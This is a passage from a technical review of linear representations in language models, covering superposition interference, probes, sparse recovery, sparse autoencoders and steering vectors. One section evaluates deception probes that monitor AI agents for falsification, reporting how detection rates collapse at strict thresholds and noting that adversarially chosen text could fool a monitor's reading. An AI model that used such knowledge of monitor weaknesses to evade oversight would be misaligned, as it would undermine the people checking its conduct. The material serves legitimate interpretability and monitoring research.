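The terms after α₁ are interference. Dot products between random directions have a standard deviation of 1/√d, so when the other k − 1 coefficients all equal 1, the error in the reading has a standard deviation of √((k − 1)/d). In 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.16 for 100 active concepts and 0.31 for 400.

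An error of 0.16 hardly matters for a concept with a coefficient of 1, but it would hide one with a coefficient of 0.2. A single other concept with a coefficient of 10 causes an error of about 0.16, as much as many weak concepts combined.

These figures assume random directions, but training can't make the average overlap much smaller. The overview *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a lower limit on the total squared overlap among the directions in any set. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the limit is only 0.4% below the value for random ones. Training can still affect which concepts overlap.

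Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied a small network that compresses lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Words that often occur together got similar directions, so the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". This interference helps on ordinary text, because a passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas. But it also means that the reading partly reflects context, so it is too high for a passage about December that has nothing to do with Christmas. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case in which correlated concepts merged into a single feature, so that no method can recover their separate coefficients from the activation.

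### Adding an error in the direction

If the estimated direction θ is at an angle φ to the true direction z, the reading is α cos φ + e sin φ, where α is the true coefficient and e is the activation's component along the direction of the error in θ. Researchers could correct the first term by dividing the reading by cos φ, but only if they knew φ.

The second term depends on what the error contains. In the example with 100 active concepts, h has a length of about 10, and its component along a random direction is typically 10/64, or 0.16. With φ at 20 degrees, a random error contributes about 0.05. The total error from other concepts stays at about 0.16, because the reading along θ includes slightly less of the interference along z. Even at 45 degrees, the reading for a coefficient of 1 averages 0.71, which is 4.5 standard deviations from zero.

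This is much smaller than the earlier figures for projection removal, which were based on an activation with thousands of coefficients about as large as α. If only 100 concepts are active, a random error in the direction has little effect on the reading. A systematic error can have a much larger effect. For example, a 20-degree tilt towards text length adds 1.0 to the reading when length has a coefficient of 3.

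### How many concepts a model can store and read

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of concept directions multiplied by their coefficients. Linear accessibility means that each concept also has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation is close to that concept's coefficient. A model could satisfy linear representation without satisfying linear accessibility.

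A concept's probe vector can point in a different direction from the concept itself. In the earlier example of two concepts 60 degrees apart, each with a coefficient of 2, the activation's dot product with z₁ was 3 instead of 2. If z₄ is the other direction, the vector b = (4/3)(z₁ − 0.5z₄) has a dot product of 1 with z₁ and 0 with z₄, so its dot product with the activation is 2, the correct coefficient. In the terms used earlier, b is the filter and z₁ is the pattern. Garg and colleagues show that a concept's probe vector and its direction can be almost perpendicular, if the vectors can be long enough. But when concepts outnumber dimensions, no probe vector can be perpendicular to all the other concepts' directions.

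They then ask how many dimensions are needed to store m concepts if every coefficient must be readable to within ε. At most k concepts are active at once, with coefficients between −1 and 1. One solution is to choose directions whose pairwise cosines are all below ε/k. The interference then adds up to less than ε, even if it all has the same sign. Random directions meet this condition when d is roughly k² ln m / ε², because their cosines shrink only as 1/√d.

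Garg and colleagues also prove that no choice of directions and probe vectors can do much better. If d is too small, some probe vector overlaps by more than ε/k with the directions of at least 2k other concepts. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so a text containing exactly k of the corresponding concepts produces an error above ε.

Under this result, doubling the number of dimensions roughly squares the number of concepts that fit. Texts that activate many concepts at once are a harder case, because doubling the number of active concepts requires about four times as many dimensions.

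The k² comes from requiring that every combination of concepts be readable. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) considers a typical combination instead. When interference terms have random signs, their sum grows as √k rather than k, so the number of dimensions only needs to grow in proportion to k.

The table compares these requirements for a million concepts with 100 active, an example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). Sparse recovery, in the first row, is a nonlinear method explained below. The third column uses the formula without constants, and the last column includes them where they are known. For linear reading, the last column allows an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure.

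| What must be readable | Formula for d | Formula alone | With constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination, by sparse recovery | k ln(m/k) | 920 | about 1,840 |
| A typical combination, linearly | k ln m | 1,380 | 15,300 |
| Every combination, linearly (minimum) | (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | 20,000 | unknown |
| Every combination, linearly (sufficient) | k² ln m | 138,000 | 2.6 million |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the figures of 920 and 20,000 with a typical model width of 4,096 and conclude that this is wide enough for sparse recovery but not for linear reading. Their conclusion is less clear-cut than it looks, because the constants change some figures by a factor of ten or more and nobody knows m or k for a real model.

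A monitor can also read the coefficient of just one concept. With 100 active concepts of size 1 and 4,096 dimensions, the reading for an absent concept exceeds 0.5 about 0.07% of the time, which is a low false-alarm rate for one concept. But if there are a million concepts, a list of every concept with a reading above 0.5 would contain nearly all of the 100 active ones and about 690 absent ones.

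The worst case still matters if someone is trying to defeat the monitor. Among a million random directions, the 99 that overlap most with z₁ have cosines of about 0.06. A text containing exactly those 99 concepts would produce a reading of about 6 for an absent concept, and reversing their signs would hide a concept that is present. Such a text is very unlikely to occur by chance and may be impossible to write, but an average error rate would not reveal this possibility.

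### Sparse recovery

Sparse recovery estimates all the coefficients together. Given the activation h and a dictionary of all concept directions, it searches for a small set of concepts whose weighted directions add up to h. A common version minimises the squared mismatch plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

The three overlapping directions from the earlier crowding example, a = (1, 0), b = (0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, 0.87), show how a linear reading and sparse recovery differ. If a text contains only b, with a coefficient of 2, the activation is (1, 1.73). The dot products are 1 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c, so a linear reading suggests that all three concepts are present. Sparse recovery compares combinations that add up to the activation exactly, such as 2b and 2a + 2c, and chooses the one with the smallest sum of coefficients. The sums are 2 and 4, so it correctly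 chooses 2b. As before, this works only if texts never contain a and c together.

Both linear reading and sparse recovery assume that concept vectors add. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with an image model in *From superposition to sparse codes*. The vector for a picture of an elephant plus the vector for a picture of a pink ball was close to the vector for a picture of both. They report that the similarity was statistically significant over ten such examples. This is suggestive but provides little evidence about abstract concepts in text.

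A greedy version of sparse recovery finds the strongest concept, subtracts it from the activation, and repeats this on what remains. Vompa finds that this method suits language models because a few of their coefficients are much larger than the rest. Subtracting one concept with a coefficient of 10 removes as much interference as subtracting 100 concepts with a coefficient of 1.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested sparse recovery on artificial data in which they knew the true directions. The test data contained combinations of concepts that were absent from the training data. For example, concept 1 might always occur with concept 2 in training but with concept 3 in the test. A linear probe for concept 1 can then learn to rely partly on concept 2, and fail when one occurs without the other. Sparse recovery with the true directions classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, whether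 there were 50 concepts or 10,000.

When the dictionary also had to be learned from data, sparse recovery still outperformed a linear probe for up to 500 concepts, at 92% against 83%. With 5,000 concepts, the learned directions had a cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and the advantage disappeared. Sparse recovery requires estimating the directions of all the concepts rather than just one, which is a much larger problem.

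Sparse recovery has so far shown only small gains on real activations. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 95.8% accuracy with a learned dictionary, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe. These tests used familiar combinations of concepts, where we expect the smallest advantage. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

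### Concepts that are active together and overlap

Interference is hardest to remove when the active concepts have similar directions. Suppose two concepts have unit-length directions with a cosine of c. A probe vector that reads the first concept's coefficient without responding to the second must have a length of at least 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.15 for a cosine of 0.5, 2.3 for 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. The probe multiplies any remaining noise in the activation by its length. Projecting onto the first direction alone avoids this amplification but leaves the second concept's interference in the reading.

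Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, prove a related result for a probe vector that is slightly wrong. If the vector differs from the ideal one by at most η, the extra error is at most η times the length of h. For 100 perpendicular concepts with coefficients of 1, that length is 10. If every pair has a cosine of 0.5, the contributions reinforce one another and the length is 71, so the same small mistake can cause a seven times larger error. (The published bound is looser than it needs to be, because it uses k where √k would be enough.)

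Harmfulness and refusal, which usually occur together in chat models, could be an example. In such cases, the training data provide little information about the separate directions, and the coefficient readings are most sensitive to those directions.

Lu and colleagues also looked for the effect in the models' own behaviour, using questions such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, which combine two facts that the model knows separately. They computed the overlap from activations for the two simpler questions, without running the combined one. In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy fell as overlap rose, with a correlation of −0.86 across groups of questions, though grouping averages out most of the variation between questions. For individual examples in an artificial command-following task, the correlations were only −0.07 to −0.28 in models trained on 4% or 8% of the possible commands. Overlap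 may therefore help to find difficult kinds of input, but it is a poor predictor for any one input.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

A sparse autoencoder also estimates many coefficients at once, but it computes them in a single pass through a trained encoder instead of running a new search for each activation. Its coefficients could make better inputs for a probe than the raw activation, especially when labels are scarce. A probe on 16 candidate concepts has far fewer ways to fit the training examples by accident than a probe on the activation's 4,096 entries.

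Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of flipped labels from 0 to 50%. For scarce and unbalanced data, they used validation data to choose among five ordinary kinds of probe, then added probes based on sparse autoencoders to the options.

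The extra choices did not improve average performance in any setting. With noisy labels, where validation data are unreliable, a single autoencoder probe did worse on average than logistic regression in a direct comparison. This comparison is fairer than most because it doesn't pick the best autoencoder after seeing the test results. But it tests classification, so it doesn't show how close the autoencoder's coefficients are to the true ones.

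Plain probes also did better on eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language. One autoencoder feature separated texts with and without the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 in French translation. It was inactive on the French phrase, so it represented the English words rather than the concept.

The autoencoders did help expose faulty data. In a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately than logistic regression did. Another feature showed that the AI-written texts in a different dataset ended with a full stop more often than the human-written ones. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find the same problems with ordinary probes once they knew to look for them.

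Part of the explanation may be that a standard encoder is only a linear reading followed by a threshold, as Vompa points out. Interference therefore affects it much as it affects a plain probe. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the learned directions. When they kept an autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with a full search, recovery hardly improved.

Better assumptions about the data might give better directions. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) observe that sparse autoencoders treat neighbouring patches of an image as unrelated, although an object usually covers several. Encouraging neighbouring patches to share concepts improved recovery in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data. Neighbouring tokens in a text are also related, but the paper's experiments cover only images.

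### Deception probes at fixed thresholds

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, but a monitor in use also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports both AUROC and detection rates at set thresholds for probes that detect deception by AI agents. The probes used layer 27 activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of Gemini-based agents. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

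If the readings were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, an AUROC of 0.979 would imply detection rates of about 79% and 71%. The comparison is rough because the threshold applied to single turns and the detection rate to whole transcripts. Still, the steep fall suggests that some neutral turns get readings as high as those for clear falsification, which can happen even when the AUROC is close to 1.

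Suppose the same rates applied to 100,000 conversations, 100 of which contain falsification. At the 2% threshold, the monitor would catch 57 of them and raise about 2,000 false alarms. The 1% threshold would halve the false alarms but catch only 19, so an even smaller share of its alarms would be correct. The probe also reads the activations of a model processing a transcript it didn't write, so it may detect deception visible in the text but can't show what the deceiving model represented.

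How well a probe works on unfamiliar data depends on its training data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes for Gemma 3 models were fragile when their training texts had little variety. Training on several writing styles raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983 in the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models. This is good evidence that much of the fragility comes from the training data. But those figures are as high as the one in *AgentDecept*, so they alone don't show that a strict threshold would work.

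A new style is also a milder change than a new kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by 0.032 with one general probe and by 0.108 with a probe matched to each type of deception. They chose the matches after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit. The choice of instructions for creating the contrasting examples accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance. The researchers recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception to catch and use a separate probe for each.

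Role-play is another difficult change, because a character can say false things without anyone being deceived. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception on conversations in which the model plays a persona with false beliefs. A truth probe trained on bare factual statements could do poorly on these conversations just because they are in chat format, so the researchers also trained a version on chat data.

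None of these four studies tests a probe for harmfulness. Such a test would need requests that separate harmfulness from refusal. It would also have to keep the threshold from the original data, because choosing a new one on the test set would hide the kind of failure that matters in use.

### Ranking inputs and measuring amounts

AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks inputs, so doubling every reading, adding a constant, or making any other change that preserves their order leaves it the same. These changes can still alter the error rates at a fixed threshold. If readings on Braun's scale, where the class means are −1 and +1, are normally distributed with an AUROC of 0.979, a threshold of 0.43 gives 2% false alarms. If every reading on a new kind of text is 0.7 higher, the AUROC is still 0.979, but the same threshold gives 15% false alarms.

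A probe that ranks harmful texts above harmless ones may not rank the harmful texts correctly among themselves. It could give a mild insult a higher reading than instructions for a weapon and still have a perfect AUROC, provided both readings exceeded those of all the harmless texts.

Researchers can calibrate a probe so that 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 are harmful. The score then estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, not how much of the concept it contains. The calibration also depends on the mix of texts. If half the calibration texts were harmful but only one in a thousand is harmful in use, a text scored at 0.9 has about a 0.9% chance of being harmful, even if the features of harmful and harmless texts haven't changed.

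A readout that minimises the average error also gives inaccurate coefficients. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* compares simple dot products with the best linear readout for uncorrelated concepts whose directions are evenly spread. For a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the best readout has a squared error 244 times smaller because it multiplies every dot product by about 0.004. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so a reading near zero is usually right, but a concept with a coefficient of 1 also gets a reading of only about 0.004. This scaling does not change how texts rank on any one concept.

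Steering can't provide the missing scale, because researchers choose λ themselves. To get one, they would need texts independently rated for how strongly they express the concept, for example by people judging how harmful each one is. They would also have to assume that equal steps in the ratings correspond to equal steps in the coefficient.

The difference in a concept's coefficient between two closely matched texts is easier to estimate than the coefficient in either text alone, because the concepts they share cause the same interference in both, and it cancels out. Suppose that two versions of a text each have 99 active concepts besides the one of interest, and share 94 of them. If all coefficients are 1 and the directions are random in 4,096 dimensions, the error in the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.22 for two unrelated texts. A probe may therefore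 detect fairly accurately whether rewriting an answer made it more harmful, even when its reading for either version alone is unreliable.

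## Whether steering fails because of noise or because of a wrong model

Steering can fail more visibly than a monitor that misreads a coefficient, because it can leave the model's behaviour unchanged or move it the wrong way. If these failures come from sampling noise in the estimated direction, using more contrastive pairs should fix them. If the linear model is wrong, so that no single direction controls the behaviour across inputs, the failures should persist even when adding pairs no longer changes the estimate.

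If steering kept failing as more pairs were added, that would rule out sampling noise as the cause. It wouldn't prove that the linear model is wrong, because badly matched pairs can make the estimated direction converge to the wrong one.

### Questions that move the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) was the first study of how steering varies from one input to the next. Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested 40 sets of multiple-choice questions on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and computed each vector from 40% of a set, typically 400 questions. For each test question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A question's steerability is the slope of the best-fit line of this difference against steering strength. If the slope is negative,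 the question is anti-steerable, meaning that steering towards the behaviour makes the model less likely to choose the answer that shows it.

The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. Where steering worked poorly, the slopes often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. In some datasets, much of this variation depended on the letter of the answer. Some behaviours were easier to steer when answer A expressed them, and others when B did. There was a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues had split the training examples equally between the letters, so an unequal mix can't have caused this.

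A vector that represents the behaviour perfectly could still produce this pattern. Suppose that it also raises the logit of A relative to B by 1 on every question. This works against the behaviour whenever B expresses it, so on its own it would make half of the questions anti-steerable. For steering to work, later layers must also connect the behaviour with the letter that stands for it in each question. If this connection contributes 0.5, the total effects are 1.5 and −0.5, which gives two clusters and a positive average. More pairs wouldn't remove the fixed push towards A, but researchers could cancel it in the measurements by asking every question with the answers in both orders. In other datasets the letters explained little of the variation, so this bias can't be the only cause.

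Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama were usually easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.769. When an added instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the correlation between the two language models was 0.586. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Either faulty data or a wrong model could explain this pattern. Both language models received the same questions, so badly matched pairs would harm both vectors. But two language models trained on similar text could also lack a single direction for the same behaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest that steering may fail because the dataset is small or low-quality, because the representation is non-linear, or because a language model treats one behaviour as several separate ones.

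They also point out that success on familiar prompts is weak evidence for the linear hypothesis, because any smooth function looks linear over a short enough distance. A stronger test is whether a vector from one kind of prompt works on another, and theirs mostly did. The rank correlation between steerability on the original and changed prompts was 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen, although the effects were weaker on average. Transfer tended to be worse when the change of prompt had already altered the model's unsteered behaviour.

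### Agreement between pairs

Braun looked for properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours can be steered. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the activation difference of each training pair. The other is separation, the gap between the two class means along the steering vector divided by the spread within the classes. Across 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, both had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect of steering and with the share of anti-steerable questions, where steering has the opposite of the intended effect. That share was between 9.5% and 22.5% for the six most steerable behaviours, depending on the type of training prompt, and about half for the six least steerable.

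Agreement is closely related to T, the ratio of pair-to-pair scatter to signal that determines how many pairs are needed to estimate a direction. If the scatter is spread over many dimensions, the average cosine is about 1/√(1 + T), or 0.5 when T is 3 and 0.25 when T is 15. Behaviours with low agreement therefore have noisier vectors as well as less evidence of a shared direction. Braun's correlations would be expected whether steering fails because of noise or because of a wrong model, so they can't be used to tell which is responsible.

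Braun used 250 pairs for each vector, and by that point most directions had nearly stopped changing. Even if T is 24, a vector estimated from that many pairs has a cosine of 0.96 with its limit δ. Suppose that a third of questions are anti-steerable, roughly Braun's overall figure, and that steering effects are normally distributed across questions. If sampling error only shortens the push along δ, unlimited data would lower the anti-steerable share from 33.3% to about 32.6%.

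The results for instruction prompts support the same conclusion, since their vectors stabilized fastest but steered no more reliably than the others. Across all seven prompt types, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of questions. Because the vectors were so stable, sampling noise can't be the main cause of such frequent failures.

Braun attributes the unreliability to the form of the edit, arguing that a constant vector is too simple to match how the model represents many behaviours. Braun also argues that better training data probably won't help, because seven quite different prompt types gave similar results. But all seven used the same underlying questions, so a flaw in the questions would affect every vector. The questions on which steering worked also differed between prompt types. If steering failed on a question only because of how the model represents the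 behaviour, it should fail with all seven vectors. Some failures therefore seem to come from the particular vector.

The instruction prompts also weaken the case that agreement makes steering succeed, because they raised agreement between pairs without clearly improving steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious than the later thesis. It accepts that either a missing linear direction or poorly chosen training data could explain low agreement, which seems the better reading of the evidence.

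When pair differences disagree, they partly cancel, so their average is a shorter vector and the same λ gives a smaller push. This could explain part of the weaker average effect for behaviours with low agreement. It doesn't explain why steering moves so many questions the wrong way, since a smaller push in the same direction should usually weaken the effect without reversing it.

Braun found that some behaviours whose classes overlapped along the difference of means were fully separable along an LDA direction. However, Braun measured the separation on the 1,000 activations used for fitting, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of so few points. Only separation on new texts would be evidence that a good linear direction exists and that the difference of means misses it.

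### Signal-to-noise ratios in real and synthetic data

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extends this work to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets on character traits, truthfulness and safety. It defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes. If the two texts in a pair varied independently, this ratio would be about 1/T. Its alignment measure is Braun's directional agreement. Manifold capacity reflects how few random dimensions are enough to keep the two classes' activations apart, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the pair differences occupy.

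They correlated each measure with steerability across all datasets and layers, then ran a separate experiment on synthetic activations with a known concept direction. The second column below gives the range over the six models.

| Measure | Correlation with steerability | Rank correlation with recovery of the true direction, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.91 |
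| Alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.42 |

These results show that Braun's finding extends beyond one old model. After Bhattarai and Alhanai removed average differences between datasets, the signal-to-noise ratio still correlated with steerability at 0.74, so it also helps predict which layer to steer. They checked vector length too, and it probably isn't the whole explanation. On the character-trait datasets, the full ratio generally predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone, with one model as an exception.

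In the synthetic experiment, each activation was a sum of the target concept and 20 to 120 other active concepts, drawn from a larger set of overlapping directions. The target's average coefficient was 0.2 to 1.8 higher in the positive examples than in the negative ones. The other concepts had the same distribution in both groups, so their contributions would cancel with unlimited data and the difference of means would converge to the true direction. With 400 pairs they didn't cancel completely, so a steering vector can be badly contaminated by other concepts even when the target concept is perfectly linear.

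Bhattarai and Alhanai interpret the high correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and recovery as evidence that the ratio predicts steering because it indicates how close the vector is to the true direction. But they used 400 pairs in every setting. With the number of pairs fixed, the earlier formula for sampling error implies that recovery depends almost entirely on this ratio, so we would expect a correlation near 1. The formula also explains why the maximum overlap between concept directions had no effect.

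The synthetic data were also much noisier than Braun's. If the other concepts vary independently between the two texts of a pair, T is roughly 150 in the easiest setting and more than 50,000 in the hardest. With 400 pairs, the expected cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 0.85 in the easiest setting and below 0.1 in the hardest. For most of Braun's behaviours, T is at most about 24, so 400 pairs would give an expected cosine of at least 0.97.

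The experiment shows that noise can spoil the direction of a linear concept, but not that it does so in typical steering datasets. In real models, a low ratio could instead mean that the behaviour moves activations in different directions on different questions, or that it changes them only slightly compared with everything else, so that a push of that size is weak. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. To test the noise explanation, they would have needed to vary the number of pairs.

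### Concepts that are readable but do not reach the output

A direction can also fail because the model doesn't use it at the layer where researchers add it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tests for this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final word vectors to an activation from an earlier layer as if it came from the last layer. The linear accessibility of a concept at a layer is the share of prompts for which the correct next word ranks first under this method. For example, "France" should rank first after "Paris is the capital of". Measuring linear accessibility requires no steering or training.

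Billa took 24 families of prompts, each with two possible answers, and compared each family's highest accessibility in any layer with the largest probability increase that steering produced. On Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation was 0.86, but much of that comes from families that scored close to zero on both measures. Among families with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 on Gemma 2 2B, but at least 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models.

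For five broader sets of prompts, accessibility in Gemma 2 2B was zero from layer 0 to layer 15, and steering at the middle layer had almost no effect. Adding a Paris vector at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but adding one at layer 13 had no effect. Yet a trained linear probe classified the activations with more than 93% accuracy at every layer.

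Billa divides the results into three regimes. If even a non-linear probe can't recover the answer, no steering method should work. If the non-linear probe succeeds but accessibility is low, a difference of means should fail, though other methods may work. If accessibility is high, a difference of means should be enough. Billa describes the middle regime as non-linear encoding, but the trained linear probe's success suggests that at least some of the relevant information is linearly readable there. Later layers seem not to turn a push along the measured direction into the intended word. Neither more pairs nor a better estimate of the same direction would fix this.

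Noise may still have weakened some of Billa's vectors, because each answer in the 24 families had only about 22 examples. If T is 24, a vector estimated from that many examples would have a cosine of about 0.69 with δ. Such a vector should steer less strongly, but noise alone wouldn't explain why steering fails in early layers and works in later ones.

Accessibility is less useful for behaviours that no single word expresses. Most successful steering of character traits uses middle layers, and Billa's demonstration on refusal worked at the middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Some single words are also exceptions. A gender family had an accessibility of 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to a starting probability of about 0.4, but that leaves plenty of room for an increase.

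### Why a good detector may steer worse than a prompt

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with simpler ways to control a model. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and 144 training examples for each concept, half of them positive. Prompting the model to express the concept worked best for control, followed by fine-tuning. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. Sparse autoencoders did worse on both tasks, though a follow-up, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), claims in its title that they can outperform simple baselines.

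Part of the gap comes from differences in what the two tests require. A text's detection score is the highest reading on any of its tokens, so one revealing word can be enough to detect the concept. For steering, a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a single zero gives 0. A steering vector pushes every token in the same direction, while a prompted model can include the concept only where it fits.

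The training data may also favour detection over steering. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, but the ordinary negative examples came from the Gemma model that the researchers planned to steer. The difference of means therefore probably includes differences between the two models' writing. Those differences would help separate positive texts from ordinary negatives in the test data, but pushing Gemma towards GPT-4o mini's style wouldn't make it mention the concept. The test data also includes harder negatives written by GPT-4o mini, which authorship doesn't distinguish from the positives. Because all the concepts share the ordinary negatives, researchers could test for this bias by checking whether the vectors for unrelated concepts have a common component.

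The best direction for detecting a concept can also differ from the best one for controlling it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, constructed a series of directions running from an LDA-like classifier to the difference of means. They compared these directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that the angle between the best detection and control directions was close to 0 degrees for answer format but about 83 degrees for hallucination. At 83 degrees, a push along the detection direction moves the activation only 12% as far along the control direction.

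The effect of steering can even have the wrong sign. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions that separate texts with and without a concept very well but consistently suppress the concept when added. If steering changes the log-odds by λ(w · θ), a good detector θ can still have a negative dot product with w, the direction to which later layers respond. Unlike the anti-steerable examples in Tan and colleagues' work, this reversal is consistent across inputs. Estimating θ from more pairs wouldn't correct it, but reversing the sign of λ would.

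These results explain why a probe may steer badly, but they don't fully explain the AxBench results. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering works better at the difference-of-means end of the series, but in AxBench the difference of means still did worse than a prompt.

Steering can have unequal effects across inputs even when the linear model is right. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting that they didn't know an answer. This raised the rate of such admissions by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it consistently gave the same wrong answer. An equal push on the log-odds could produce this difference in rates, as in the persona experiments by Bigelow et al. Tan et al. and Braun measured logits rather than rates, so this can't explain their anti-steerable examples.

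### Which explanation covers which failures

Sampling noise best explains failures of vectors computed from a few dozen examples, or from data in which the concept is very weak. Said and colleagues' Yoruba directions, which differed greatly between groups of topics, are a plausible example. Noise doesn't explain why steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of Braun's questions even after the vectors had nearly converged.

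Badly matched pairs could explain many of those persistent failures, and also why some vectors detect a concept through features that usually accompany it. A wrong linear model is a better explanation when a vector works in one context and reverses in another, as in Lampinen and colleagues' chakra conversation. The cylindrical account also predicts failures that depend on the prompt. Billa's middle-layer results don't fit neatly into any of these groups, because the concept was linearly readable but steering along its measured direction had little effect.

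To tell whether noise or a wrong model is the cause, researchers could choose several behaviours that are easy to steer and several that are hard. For each behaviour, they would compute vectors from separate sets of 25 to 3,000 pairs and scale them to the same length, so that no vector fails just because it is short. They would test every vector on the same new questions, with the answers in both orders. If noise is the problem, steering should fail on different questions with different small-sample vectors, and fail less often as the sets grow. If steering keeps failing on the same questions with vectors from separate large sets, noise isn't the cause.

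They would then rebuild the pairs so that the two groups have the same authors, lengths, topics and wording, apart from what the behaviour requires. Finally, they would use gradient descent on thousands of questions to train one constant vector to produce the behaviour, and test it on new questions. This vector doesn't depend on contrastive pairs, so it shows roughly how well any constant vector can work at that layer. The table gives the expected results.

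| Cause of failure | More pairs of the same kind | Better-matched pairs | One vector trained on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Fewer failures | Little change | Fewer failures |
| Badly matched pairs | Little change | Fewer failures | Fewer failures |
| Readable direction that later layers don't use | Little change | Little change | Fewer failures, with a different direction |
| No single push that works across inputs | Little change | Little change | Many failures remain |

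If many failures remain in the last test, researchers should also train an edit whose direction depends on the input. If that edit works on new questions, the constant vector was the problem, but if it fails too, the problem may be the layer or the training. They would also need to check free-form answers, because a trained vector could raise the logit of the right letter without changing the behaviour.

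AxBench includes methods close to the trained vector in this experiment. One trains a constant vector to make the positive responses more likely, and prompting still outperformed it. A constant push may be too simple, but the training may also have overfitted, since it used only 72 positive examples per concept. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, trains a single direction for detection and steering together. During training, it sets the size of the push from the strongest readings in the text. It was the only steering-vector method competitive with prompting and fine-tuning, which suggests that at least some failures come from how researchers choose the direction and strength, not from using a single direction.

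## What an edit costs in other abilities

Even when steering produces the intended behaviour, it can make a model worse at unrelated tasks. A constant push changes the activations for every input, including questions about law or programming where the behaviour is irrelevant. With a perfect direction z, the push changes only one coefficient, but later layers turn that change into small shifts in the scores of thousands of words, including possible answers to the question. An error in the direction makes the harm to other tasks worse, because researchers then need a larger push to get the same effect.

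### A linear gain and a quadratic loss

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, prove one theorem about how steering improves alignment and another about how it reduces helpfulness. They measure alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, which ranges from −1 to 1, and write B₀ for its value without steering. They measure helpfulness as the probability of the correct answer to a question that has one, which is closer to accuracy than to what people usually mean by helpfulness.

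They make three assumptions about how steering changes the final layer's activation:

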